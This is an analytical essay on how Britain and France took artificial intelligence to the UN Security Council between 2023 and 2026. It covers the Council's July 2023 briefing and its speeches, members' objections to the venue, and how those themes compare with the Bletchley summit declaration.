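# Britain, France and artificial intelligence in the UN Security Council, 2023 to 2026, beside the AI summits they hosted

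## What the Security Council, the AI summits and the UN's other AI bodies each do

Britain and France are two of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, and each has hosted an international summit on artificial intelligence (AI). Britain convened the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023 and hosted the first summit that November at Bletchley Park, north of London. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and co-organised an informal Council meeting on AI that April. It is not obvious why a government that can call its own summit should also take the subject to the Council.

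The record allows three readings:

- Support: Britain and France use the Council to advance the summits, by carrying their themes to a wider audience.
- Competition: the Council serves as a rival venue, which draws attention or authority away from the summits.
- Separate tracks: the Council handles a task that the summits do not cover, above all AI in war.

Which of them is plausible depends in part on what each body has the power to do.

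### The Security Council

The Security Council gets its powers from the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. In *Chapter V* of the Charter, member states give the Council "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security" and agree to carry out its decisions. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot stand for immediate re-election. The Charter, written in 1945, doesn't mention AI, so a government that wants the Council to discuss it must link it to peace and security. Article 26, which makes the Council responsible for plans to regulate armaments, could provide that link, but the Council has barely used it in decades. The Council dissolved its commission on conventional arms in 1952 and has played no substantive part in arms regulation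 since, according to *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide by Security Council Report, an independent research organisation in New York.

A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against. An abstention does not block it. The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, which include adding an item to the agenda and inviting an outside speaker. A permanent member that thinks AI is outside the Council's remit can therefore block a resolution by itself, but not a meeting. Security Council Report also describes a "hidden" veto, where sponsors never table a draft because they expect a permanent member to block it. Such cases leave little trace, so the lack of a text on a subject is poor evidence that nobody wanted one. Britain and France last used the veto in December 1989, according to the same organisation's count, which runs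 to 2019. The veto matters to them mostly because the other three permanent members can use it against their drafts.

The presidency passes from member to member each month in the English alphabetical order of their names, so each of the fifteen members holds it roughly every fifteen months. Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecasts* list South Korea (under "Republic of Korea") in September 2025, then Russia, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The president calls meetings, approves the provisional agenda and usually adds a few events on subjects its government cares about. The other members must agree to the monthly programme, which the ambassadors normally settle over breakfast on the first working day. Twice in 2018 and 2019 they failed to agree on time, because of disputes over meetings on Nicaragua and Kosovo, but both meetings took place. Britain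 followed the usual form when it chose AI as a subject in 2023. In *Letter dated 14 July 2023*, its ambassador, Barbara Woodward (2023), told the Secretary-General that Britain intended to hold a briefing on AI four days later, and attached a concept note, the paper in which a presidency sets out a meeting's purpose and questions.

### Meetings, and the texts that may follow

The word "briefing" in that letter has a fixed meaning. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the current compendium of its working methods, defines the Council's public meeting formats, three of which matter for AI.

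| Format | Who convenes it | Who speaks | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | The president, after consulting the members | Invited briefers, then Council members | A verbatim record |
| Open debate | The president, after consulting the members | Council members, and other states that ask to take part; briefers are optional | A verbatim record |
| Arria-formula meeting | Any Council member or group of members | Whomever the organisers invite | Usually no written record; often a webcast |

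The choice between a briefing and an open debate determines whether UN members outside the Council can speak. At a briefing, they can only sit in the chamber and listen. Whatever the format, Council members encourage everyone to finish within five minutes, so a minister who doesn't mention a summit may have left it out on purpose or may have run out of time.

Arria-formula meetings are named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador, who in March 1992 wanted the Council to hear a Bosnian Croat priest's eyewitness account of the war in Bosnia. No existing format allowed it, so Arria invited the other members to meet the priest over coffee in the delegates' lounge. Organisers still do not need the agreement of the full Council, and members who dislike the topic can stay away. The meetings "do not constitute an activity of the Council", according to a UN Secretariat note quoted on the website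 The Procedure of the UN Security Council. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019) explains that organisers work around this by asking the UN to circulate a concept note or summary as a Council document. Otherwise the evidence consists of webcasts and any speeches governments choose to publish, as the Republic of Slovenia did after an Arria-formula meeting on AI. Members have sometimes used the format because they could not agree on a formal meeting; Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* gives a session in December 2007 as an example. They also use it to hear people who would struggle to get into the chamber, so the format alone does not show which reason a host had.

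A meeting of any kind may end without an agreed text. The strongest text is a resolution, which the members adopt by vote. States must comply with a resolution where the Council "decides" something, but "calls upon" introduces only a recommendation. A presidential statement also counts as a Council decision, but it requires consensus, so any of the fifteen members, including the elected ones, can block it. Press statements also need the agreement of all fifteen, but they are not decisions. A formal meeting that produces no agreed text still leaves a verbatim record of fifteen or more national positions, which does not commit the Council as a body.

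The Security Council has agreed few formal products on technology. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) attributes this to divisions among states, "particularly the permanent members". On 31 December 2025 Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and international security, backed by fellow members France, Denmark and Greece but not Britain. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* interprets the statement as a way to keep the subject under discussion without taking a position on who should govern AI.

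### What a permanent seat is worth

A country does not need a permanent seat to have the Security Council discuss AI, because elected members also preside and choose their own themes. South Korea, an elected member, devoted its high-level open debate in September 2025 to AI, with President Lee Jae-myung presiding. Somalia, also elected, planned to devote its one signature event to the international rule of law, with its president in the chair, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Any elected member can also convene an Arria-formula meeting. Britain's 2023 meeting therefore reflects the British government's interest in AI rather than any privilege of its permanent seat.

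As permanent members, Britain and France can return to a theme for as long as they like, while an elected member holds the presidency once or twice and then leaves the Council. A British or French presidency that leaves AI off the programme is therefore also evidence of that country's priorities, though weak evidence, because wars and expiring mandates fill much of any month.

They also have an advantage in drafting. Council members call the country that leads negotiations on a subject its "penholder", and by about 2010 Britain, France and the United States had informally divided most country situations, and some themes, among themselves. According to Security Council Report, whichever of the three is penholder clears a draft with the other two, then negotiates with China and Russia, and only then shows it to the elected members, often close to the vote. Council members have since agreed,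 in their 2024 note, that each of them should have the chance to be penholder, and a list kept by The Procedure of the UN Security Council describes the roles as mostly self-assigned and unofficial. If the Council ever negotiated a resolution on AI, this practice would favour Britain or France as its author, but it would not help them overcome a veto by China, Russia or the United States.

### The summit series

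The AI summits have no charter and no fixed membership. Summits in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and India (2026) followed the one at Bletchley Park, and each host decides whom to invite. Before the Paris summit, which India co-chaired, a French text republished by IEU Monitoring (2025) announced almost 100 countries and more than a thousand representatives of companies and civil society, invited "in recognition of their commitment to the action promoted by the Summit". No state has a right to such an invitation, whereas any UN member can ask to speak in an open debate of the Security Council. The signatories of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) include states, the African Union Commission, the software company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. Such declarations are not legally binding. This one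 has no clause on ratification, monitoring or penalties, and its signatories describe what earlier summits produced as "voluntary commitments".

A footnote narrows the Paris text further, to "civil applications and use of AI only", which it describes as "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The footnote was not a late concession, since it was already in the draft of the same title that the Council of the European Union (2025) sent to EU delegations on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. The signatories mention humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, once and in passing. The statement does not cover autonomous weapons, the selection of targets or military command, so a government that wants to negotiate about them has to go to another forum. It can use the Security Council, the General Assembly or REAIM, a separate series of summits on responsible military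 AI that the Netherlands and South Korea began.

This is the best reason to take the separate-tracks reading seriously before looking at any speeches. The list of international AI efforts that the signatories in Paris wished to acknowledge also supports that reading. It includes General Assembly resolutions and the work of UNESCO, the OECD, the G7 and the G20, but not the Security Council.

But some dangers of civil AI are suitable subjects both for a summit on civil AI and for a Council concerned with peace. Somebody may use a chatbot built for office work to plan a cyberattack, for example. In her 2023 concept note, Woodward asked the Council to consider such dangers: the misuse of advanced systems for cyberattacks, disinformation, and the overlap of AI with biosecurity. When a British or French speaker in the Council dwells on them, the footnote is not enough to tell which reading is right.

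### The General Assembly route

In the General Assembly, each of the UN's 193 members has one vote and none has a veto. Its resolutions on subjects such as AI are recommendations. The United States initiated the first one on AI, resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, on safe and trustworthy systems for sustainable development. Like the later Paris statement, it covers only non-military AI. A Chinese-sponsored resolution on poorer countries' access to AI followed that July with American support, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. The United States and China each got an AI resolution through the Assembly within four months, while agreement in the Council remained scarce.

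In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation. It called for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern AI. The signatories at the 2025 Paris summit reaffirmed their commitment to start both and referred to "avoiding duplication" between the various efforts, so the summit supported this part of the UN's work, at least in writing.

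That December the General Assembly adopted a separate resolution, 79/239, on AI in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security. International peace and security is also the Council's field. Secretary-General António Guterres then reported to the Assembly and recommended that states begin a dedicated process open to all of them. He repeated the appeal to the Council in September 2025, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), and praised REAIM in the same speech. The Council is therefore one of several forums for military AI, which the AI summits leave out, and the only one that can bind states.

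Resolution 79/325, of August 2025, created the two bodies that the Compact had called for, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres told the Council that together they would give every country "a seat at the table", which no summit host has promised. The panel resembles the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, briefed the Council at the same September meeting and said the report's mandate came from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. If the summits have a rival inside the UN, it is more likely to be the Assembly's panel and dialogue, which do similar work for a larger membership, than the Security Council.

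## Britain's Security Council meeting of July 2023

Britain used one press release to announce both its AI summit and the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. The government had set out the policy behind them in two papers published a week apart in March 2023.

*The UK's International Technology Strategy*, published on 22 March 2023, set out how the UK government would pursue its technology policy abroad. The government promised to start an "inclusive international dialogue" on the risks of AI, and named the OECD, the Council of Europe and the UN as bodies in which Britain should play a leading role on AI. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 29 March, was a white paper, a formal statement of proposed policy. It mostly concerned rules inside Britain and contained five principles for regulators. PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, lists them in *The UK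 Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress.

On 7 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was in Washington to meet President Biden. In its press release for the visit, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government announced a summit on AI safety for that autumn. "Key countries", companies and researchers would agree on how to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks. The summit would build on discussions at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that Britain, France and others founded in 2020. In a single sentence directly after this, the government added that the foreign secretary would convene the Security Council's first briefing on AI in July. So the government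 planned the two events together, though it did not describe the Council meeting as preparation for the summit.

Five days later Sunak opened London Tech Week with a speech. According to a preview by Alliance News, *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023), he wanted Britain to be the intellectual and geographical home of AI regulation, and perhaps to host a global regulator.

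James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, explained the planned Council meeting to PassBlue on 27 June. He wanted "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI", and on how "inclusive international cooperation" could promote its safe and responsible use. In the published interview he proposed no new body, rules or Council decision, although PassBlue's headline described Britain as "angling for global oversight". The reporter, not Kariuki, brought up the coming summit.

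Woodward presented the July programme to journalists on 3 July, and VOA described the AI meeting as the centrepiece of the British presidency. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*, she wanted to encourage a multilateral approach to AI. When a reporter asked for more detail, she gave unregulated autonomous weapons and AI in control of nuclear weapons as two examples of the dangers. *UN Security Council holds first ever debate on AI, peace and security*, by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, reports that she also told the association that month that autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons were the meeting's "two big areas of concern". Both subjects are outside the scope of a summit on civil AI, so the meeting that Britain's ambassador described in early July would have fitted the separate-tracks reading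 well.

Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023), posted on 2 July, listed Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, as the outside speakers. By mid-July Britain had instead settled on Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

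### The concept note

Woodward sent out the concept note on 14 July. She gave slightly more space to what AI could do for the UN than to the dangers of AI. It could help monitor ceasefires in real time, make mine clearance more accurate, forecast where refugees will go and check compliance with sanctions.

Among the dangers, she emphasised what she called "AI frontier risks", defined as risks from "new capabilities enabled by the most recent advances in these technologies". They included cyberattacks, disinformation, biosecurity and the design of weapons of mass destruction. She also cited experts who warned that more general AI, "as yet undeveloped", might endanger humanity. In June the UK government had promised that the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". Five weeks later Britain used the same term in its note to introduce the subject to the Security Council.

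Woodward gave armed conflict one general paragraph, predicting that AI would change the nature of war and could worsen existing dangers such as cyberattacks. She did not mention autonomous weapons or the control of nuclear weapons, although she had singled out both earlier that month.

She asked little of the Council. She suggested that its members could "champion" AI's potential for preventing conflict, offer a platform to civil society experts, and affirm the importance of international cooperation. Her most practical suggestion was that they take account of AI "in relevant mandates and resolutions", which would mean adding a few lines on AI to texts the Council negotiates anyway, such as a peacekeeping mandate. She did not propose a working group, a regular meeting or a draft statement. She was more ambitious in one of her three guiding questions, which was how the Council could "better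 monitor and prevent" the risk that AI would make conflicts worse. Britain did not answer this question itself, in the note or at the meeting.

Woodward also did not mention the summit in the note. This is weak evidence against the view that the meeting was meant to support the summit. A concept note goes to every member and becomes an official UN document, so it would have been a convenient place to advertise the summit. But Woodward was writing for Britain "in its capacity as President of the Security Council", and a president's note is supposed to frame a discussion for all fifteen members. Britain could promote its own event in its national statement, and it did. The UK government noted near the top of its publicity that day, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation to manage the global implications of Artificial Intelligence*, that the session came "ahead of" the summit.

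### Cleverly's statement

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired the meeting on 18 July. Japan, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates sent junior ministers, and diplomats spoke for the other eleven members. After the three briefers spoke, Cleverly gave Britain's statement, which was about 500 words long.

He began with the benefits of AI for medicine, productivity and the climate, then explained why the Council was discussing it. He said AI could "enhance or disrupt global strategic stability", the condition in which no nuclear power has a reason to strike first. In his view, it challenged assumptions about defence and deterrence and raised moral questions about who is accountable for lethal decisions on the battlefield. He said it was already changing the speed, scale and spread of disinformation, and that it could help states and others obtain weapons of mass destruction or help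 stop them from doing so.

Cleverly gave each of these risks a sentence or two. UNA-UK noted that he said little about the two concerns Woodward had named. He referred to autonomous weapons only in the remark about accountability, and to nuclear weapons only in the words "strategic stability" and "deterrence". Although the speech was short, it also covered the four principles of British technology policy, eight international forums and the summit.

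The four principles are that AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient. Cleverly took them from the technology strategy of 22 March, not from the white paper on AI. In the strategy, they also apply to quantum computing, engineering biology, semiconductors and telecoms.

| Principle | The March strategy, on technology in general | Cleverly in the Council, on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Supports personal freedom and democratic values; standards allow innovation, data flows and trade | Supports freedom and democracy |
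| Responsible | Supports sustainable growth; respects the rule of law and human rights; lawful and accountable use of data | Respects the rule of law and human rights |
| Secure | Safe and predictable by design; protects Britain's national security, privacy and property rights | Safe and predictable by design; protects property rights, privacy and national security |
| Resilient | Reliable and trusted by the public; protects British innovation and critical systems; controls on sensitive technology | Trusted by the public; protects critical systems |

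The wording is close, but Cleverly left out the parts about British advantage, including the controls on sensitive technology. He also left out the rivalry found throughout the UK government's strategy. He had written in his foreword to the strategy that global technology standards should be "shaped by the free world", and the strategy offered other countries "a liberal alternative to authoritarianism". In the Council, with China and Russia present, he called for "global unity on essential principles", though the first of his principles was still that AI should support freedom and democracy. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, argued later in the meeting that countries should be free to build AI governance systems suited to their own national conditions. Cleverly did not suggest how the Council might reach unity on this point.

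Cleverly then listed the forums that Britain's approach would build on, starting with UNESCO, the OECD, the G20 and the AI for Good summit, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, organises in Geneva. He also named four "important partners": the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, the Council of Europe and the ITU. In June the government had mentioned only the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership, so Cleverly had added several UN efforts for a UN audience. None of the eight is a place where states negotiate limits on weapons. He didn't mention the General Assembly, and he gave the Security Council no part in governing AI, though he had opened by saying that AI would affect its work.

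Cleverly turned to the summit last. In *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, he said Britain would bring world leaders together in the autumn to discuss the dangers of AI and decide how to reduce them "through coordinated action". This is the only decision the speech mentions, and it would be made outside the UN. Chloe Smith, the science secretary, likewise said in that day's press release that governments would come to the summit to agree on "targeted, rapid, internationally coordinated action". Cleverly's sentence is the best evidence from 2023 for the support reading, because he used a speech to all fifteen Council members to announce where Britain wanted the work to happen.

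### The proposals Cleverly did not answer

Two of the briefers had just asked the UN to do more. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity on AI. He gave three models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews scientific evidence. Guterres wanted the new entity to combine several of these functions. It would pool expertise for governments that lacked it, support research, and "establish and administer" any monitoring and governance mechanisms that states agreed on. As a first step, he was setting up an advisory board to report on the options by the end of the year.

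He argued that the UN was "the ideal place" for this work because AI needs global standards. He said AI called for "a universal approach" because powerful models were already widely available, they could cross borders almost without trace, and private companies led their development.

He also wanted a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law. He wanted a general principle that humans must always keep control of nuclear weapons. He asked the Council to "exercise leadership" and show the way towards common measures for the transparency, accountability and oversight of AI.

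Yi Zeng made a smaller proposal, suggesting that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security to study near-term and long-term problems. He argued that experts would find it easier than diplomats to agree on scientific questions, and could then help Council members with their decisions. Like Guterres, he insisted on human control over nuclear weapons.

Cleverly responded to none of this. The simplest explanation is that he had a prepared text. The government had released its closing passages, including the one on the summit, as remarks he was "expected" to make, and the speech in the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), barely differs from the version on the government's website. Yi Zeng's idea may also have been new to him, but the proposal for a UN entity was not. PassBlue had already reported Guterres's interest in a UN watchdog for AI,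 and Security Council Report, in its briefing *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published the day before the meeting, expected Guterres to call for stronger multilateral governance. Britain therefore had time to add a welcome for the proposal to the speech, but did not.

This fell short of a rejection. Sunak had shown in June that he was open to a global regulator if it might be based in Britain, and a UN agency could in principle have its headquarters there. But Britain wanted the next step taken at its summit, while Guterres planned a universal body. Insofar as the two plans competed in July 2023, the Security Council was only the place where both were presented. No other member took up the working group either. China came closest when Zhang suggested that the Council "conduct in-depth studies" of AI in conflicts.

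### Jack Clark's case for testing

Clark made no request of the Council, but he told its members that governments could not leave the development of AI to a small number of competing companies. He said AI systems threatened security because they could be misused and were unpredictable. A system that helps people understand biology, for example, may also help them make a biological weapon. Developers did not understand their own systems, he said, and he compared their work to building engines without knowing the science of combustion. After release, users found capabilities that nobody had anticipated, and faults could appear that developers had missed.

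He proposed testing as the remedy. He asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of labour that anyone could buy, and pointed out that people in critical jobs, from the emergency services to the military, go through rigorous evaluation. He said there were no standards or even best practices for testing advanced AI for discrimination, misuse or safety, so governments knew less than the companies and could not hold them to account. He argued that sensible regulation would start with the ability to measure what a system can do, and that "grand policy ideas" would fail without it.

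Clark was encouraged that many governments were already emphasising tests. His examples were the European Union's planned rules, China's new rules on generative AI, an American framework for managing risk, and the coming summit, which he said would be in London. Cleverly was the only other speaker to mention the summit.

Clark's case closely fitted the summit's agenda, since the British government had said in June that participants would agree on measures to "evaluate and monitor" the main risks. This was no coincidence, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had praised Sunak's initiative in the June press release, as had Hassabis, who was first expected to speak in Clark's place. Either speaker would have come from a firm that had publicly endorsed the summit. Clark's argument doesn't depend on his employer's interests, and he warned against "regulatory capture", in which companies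 end up controlling the rules that bind them. But the practical lesson for the Council was that the useful work lay in technical evaluation, which it has no staff or expertise to do.

### France's statement

France's ambassador, Nicolas de Rivière, spoke nineteen months before his country hosted its own AI summit. He called AI the revolution of the twenty-first century and said that, in a world of competition and hybrid wars, it was essential to make it serve peace. He said it could make peacekeepers safer, help them protect civilians and involve civil society in resolving conflicts, and might one day make humanitarian aid easier to deliver. He also mentioned development, which was the theme of France's contribution to the Global Digital Compact, and the climate, where AI could improve weather forecasts and help countries keep their promises under the Paris Agreement.

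De Rivière then listed the dangers. AI would allow more sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI systems could themselves be attacked. Its military use could profoundly change the nature of conflict. He wanted the group of government experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to continue its work on a framework for autonomous weapons, so that future wars would respect humanitarian law.

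He said that, "above all", generative AI could intensify information warfare because it makes it cheap to produce false content in bulk and adapt it to each recipient. He pointed to disinformation campaigns in the Central African Republic and Mali and to those accompanying Russia's war against Ukraine, and said that foreign interference in elections was destabilising countries. He did not claim that AI had produced any of these campaigns.

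On governance, de Rivière mentioned the Global Partnership on AI, which he said France had launched, and the rules that France was helping to write in the European Union and the Council of Europe. He said the UN offered "an irreplaceable framework". He had in mind the New Agenda for Peace, the policy paper in which Guterres was about to publish his recommendations on military AI, and the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting planned for September 2024, where states could "draw up the standards of tomorrow".

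De Rivière didn't mention the British summit, but neither did any of the other thirteen members, including the United States and Japan, which had good reason to be friendly to Britain, so his silence isn't good evidence of rivalry. Cleverly referred the Council's members to the summit for decisions, whereas de Rivière referred them to the UN for standards and to Geneva for the question of weapons. France's position was closer to Guterres's than Britain's was, but de Rivière didn't explicitly support the new UN entity, and he was no more specific than Cleverly about what the Security Council itself should do.

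### Objections to the venue

Members disagreed, for varying reasons, on whether the Council was the right forum for AI, as Security Council Report had expected just before the meeting.

Dmitry Polyanskiy of Russia objected to the Council discussing AI. He said that too little was known about it and that the choice of the Council as a platform was "not obvious" to Russia. He criticised the British concept note for listing technological trends that could apply to any field, without concrete arguments connecting AI to peace and security. In his view, experts should first establish the nature and scale of the risks, which would probably take years. He said that experts in Geneva were already discussing autonomous weapons, that a General Assembly working group open to all states was discussing digital security, and that duplicating their work would be counterproductive. He also accused Western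 governments and technology companies of manipulating online content, and said that they, not AI, were the main source of danger.

His criticism of the note is partly fair. Woodward had mostly listed things that AI "could" do. Her one figure about present harm came from a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers said false information severely affected their work. That figure was not specific to AI. Guterres told the Council that AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting infrastructure and UN operations, but he named no case, and there was little evidence of actual damage from AI in July 2023.

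Still, the Council does not need proof of damage to hold a briefing. Britain was asking members to exchange views on a possible threat, and the Council had held formal meetings on cybersecurity and on technology in 2021 and 2022. Polyanskiy also weakened his own case. He had asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace and security, and he told the Council that AI agreed with Russia after reading out a reply that listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats.

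UNA-UK called the complaint about duplication "a common tactic used to stifle progress" and considered the Geneva talks on weapons a dead end. But France wanted those talks to continue, so the complaint was not merely a Russian excuse. It is weaker for the dangers that Britain had emphasised most, because neither forum Polyanskiy named was responsible for dealing with AI that helps someone design a biological weapon.

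Russia did not try to stop the meeting, and the Council adopted the agenda without a vote. Twelve days earlier, Russia had forced a procedural vote on whether Ukraine could take part in a meeting on Iran, and lost by twelve votes to two, with one abstention, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our July Forecast* (2023). It could have expected a similar result on AI, where its veto would not have applied. Polyanskiy opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, and so opposed Guterres's more ambitious models as well. He did not attack the British summit, though Russia attacked the summits later.

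Brazil and Ghana accepted that AI would affect security but objected to a small body taking charge of it. Sérgio França Danese of Brazil, who had ChatGPT write his opening paragraph, argued that people had developed AI mostly for civilian purposes and that its greatest effects would probably be civilian too. He therefore considered it premature to treat AI mainly as a matter of peace and security, and said the Council should avoid "overly" securitising it. The Council should be ready to respond to incidents, he said, but a long-term discussion belonged in the General Assembly, which includes all member states. Harold Agyeman of Ghana also argued that developing principles should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because the wider membership had an equal stake in the outcome and the technology would be hard to restrain without global consensus.

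This objection does not apply to the concept note, because Woodward had not proposed that the Council write rules for AI. Switzerland wanted the Council to monitor threats and to take its guidance on the legal framework from the Assembly, which showed that the two roles could fit together.

The objection does apply to the way Britain organised the meeting. In the same month Britain held open debates on sexual violence in conflict and on children in war, but for AI it chose a briefing, and no state outside the Council took part. The reason may have been practical, since open debates are long and Cleverly's time in New York was short. But Britain wanted "the widest coalition of international actors", in Cleverly's words, and an open debate would have allowed more states to take part.

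Ghana's argument that every state has an equal stake applies even more to the summit than to the Council, because the host chooses whom to invite to a summit, while the Council's elected members at least represent regions of the world. Neither Agyeman nor França Danese drew this conclusion in public.

China's representative, Zhang, spoke twice against exclusive clubs. He first accused "certain developed countries" of building small clubs and technological barriers to pursue hegemony and hold back other countries' development. Later he opposed "various forms of exclusive clubs" and economic decoupling, and called for cooperation under the UN framework in which developing countries would have a full voice.

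Zhang still wanted the Security Council to study AI in conflicts, and he claimed some credit for bringing the subject there. China had organised an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies with Kenya and Mexico in May 2021. Britain could call its own meeting the first only because the earlier one was informal.

Zhang did not name the summit either, and much of his complaint sounds like a response to restrictions on technology exports to China. But in June Sunak had talked of working with "likeminded allies", and the government had promised to invite "key countries" without saying which. A summit on those terms could easily become the kind of club that Zhang described. Cleverly's promise of a wide coalition was a partial answer at best, because he did not say whether it would include China.

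Several members wanted more from the Council than Britain had asked for. Malta said the Council had "an important anticipatory role" and must push for strong governance of AI. Switzerland spoke of a responsibility to monitor developments proactively. The United States welcomed further discussion of when and how the Council should act against governments or armed groups that misuse AI. If Britain had wanted to give the Council a continuing role, it would have found some support, including from the United States.

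### A meeting without a text

Woodward, who had taken over the chair by then, closed the meeting at 12.15 p.m., after a little over two hours. The Council adopted no resolution and issued no presidential or press statement. Security Council Report's review of the month mentions press statements on Cyprus and Colombia but no Council product on AI.

Britain does not appear to have sought a negotiated text. Sixteen days before the meeting, Security Council Report wrote that "no outcome is anticipated". Woodward attached no draft to her letter and mentioned none in the note, and Kariuki had spoken only of a discussion. Negotiating a text would also have taken longer than the four days between the note and the meeting.

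There is no public evidence that Britain had a text in mind. Its modest concept note and Cleverly's speech suggest that it more likely wanted the Council's attention for a morning and intended to seek agreement on AI elsewhere. It may still have wanted a text and expected Russia to prevent it. A presidential or press statement would have needed Russia's consent, which Polyanskiy's speech suggests would have been difficult to get. Members were struggling to agree even on familiar subjects that month, and were still negotiating a statement on West Africa after failing to agree on one for more than a year and a half.

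## From the Bletchley summit to the Council meeting of December 2024

Britain opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, fifteen weeks after Cleverly had announced it in the Security Council. The participating governments agreed on a joint text that day, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Comparing the Declaration with the two British texts from July shows which subjects Britain raised in New York were also included at the summit. Britain had written the July texts alone but had to negotiate the Declaration, so a subject may be missing because another government objected, rather than because Britain chose to leave it out.

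### What reached the Bletchley Declaration

| Subject | Concept note, July | Cleverly's speech, July | Bletchley Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | A frontier risk | Not mentioned | A special concern |
| Biology | A frontier risk | Not mentioned separately | A special concern |
| Weapons of mass destruction | A frontier risk | AI could help people obtain them, or help stop their spread | Not mentioned |
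| Disinformation | A frontier risk, and a threat to elections and peacekeepers | Harms democracy and stability | A risk that frontier AI may amplify |
| Loss of control over AI | Experts warn that future AI could endanger humanity | Not mentioned | A possible cause of catastrophic harm |
| War | One general paragraph | Deterrence, and accountability for lethal decisions | Not mentioned |
| UN peace operations | Several uses for AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

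Of the subjects in Woodward's concept note, the dangers she called "AI frontier risks" carried over most fully to the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration also focused on the "frontier", which it defined as general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, plus some narrower systems that could cause harm. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a text containing a version of the fear that Woodward had only attributed to experts in July, that future AI might endanger humanity.

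They explained the danger much as Clark had to the Council, saying that nobody fully understands what these models can do, so their behaviour is hard to predict. They also proposed the same remedy, testing and evaluation, and gave developers of the most powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for it. Clark's briefing had previewed the case Britain would make at Bletchley, but it probably did not cause this overlap, since Britain had already put evaluation on the summit's agenda in June.

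The Bletchley Declaration contains nothing about weapons, armed forces or conflict. The word "peace" occurs once, in the opening sentence, as something AI could enhance, and "security" occurs only in "food security" and "cybersecurity". The Declaration includes none of what Cleverly had told the Council about deterrence and lethal decisions. The signatories did not explain the omission. Fifteen months later, in Paris, a footnote first described the restriction to civil AI as the approach of the earlier summits.

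The first and most contentious of Cleverly's four principles was that AI should support freedom and democracy, but the Declaration also leaves out democracy and refers only to human rights and fundamental freedoms. It twice allows for policies that differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which is close to what Zhang had asked for in the Council. Britain got broad agreement on the Declaration, and this wording was probably part of the reason China could sign it.

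The Bletchley Declaration mentioned the UN only in the name of its Sustainable Development Goals. It referred five times to cooperation through "existing" forums but identified only one, the signatories' own series of "future international AI Safety Summits". Britain may have used the Security Council to support the summit, but the declaration gave the Council no task. It also did not respond to Guterres's proposal for a UN entity on AI.

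### Who went to Bletchley

Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, expected about 100 guests at the summit, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). He cited the small venue and the wish for a focused discussion. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government said it would bring together "a small number of countries", along with academics, companies and civil society groups that had already thought about the subject.

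Eight of the Security Council's fifteen members took part in the Bletchley summit: Brazil, China, France, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. The other seven (Albania, Ecuador, Gabon, Ghana, Malta, Mozambique and Russia) had all spoken in Britain's Council meeting but were not represented at Bletchley. Russia was the only permanent member missing. Ghana's absence is awkward for Britain, because Agyeman had argued in July that every state had an equal stake in the rules for AI. The government told the UK Parliament in a written statement that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy. That was true, since they included China and India, but only three African states were there.

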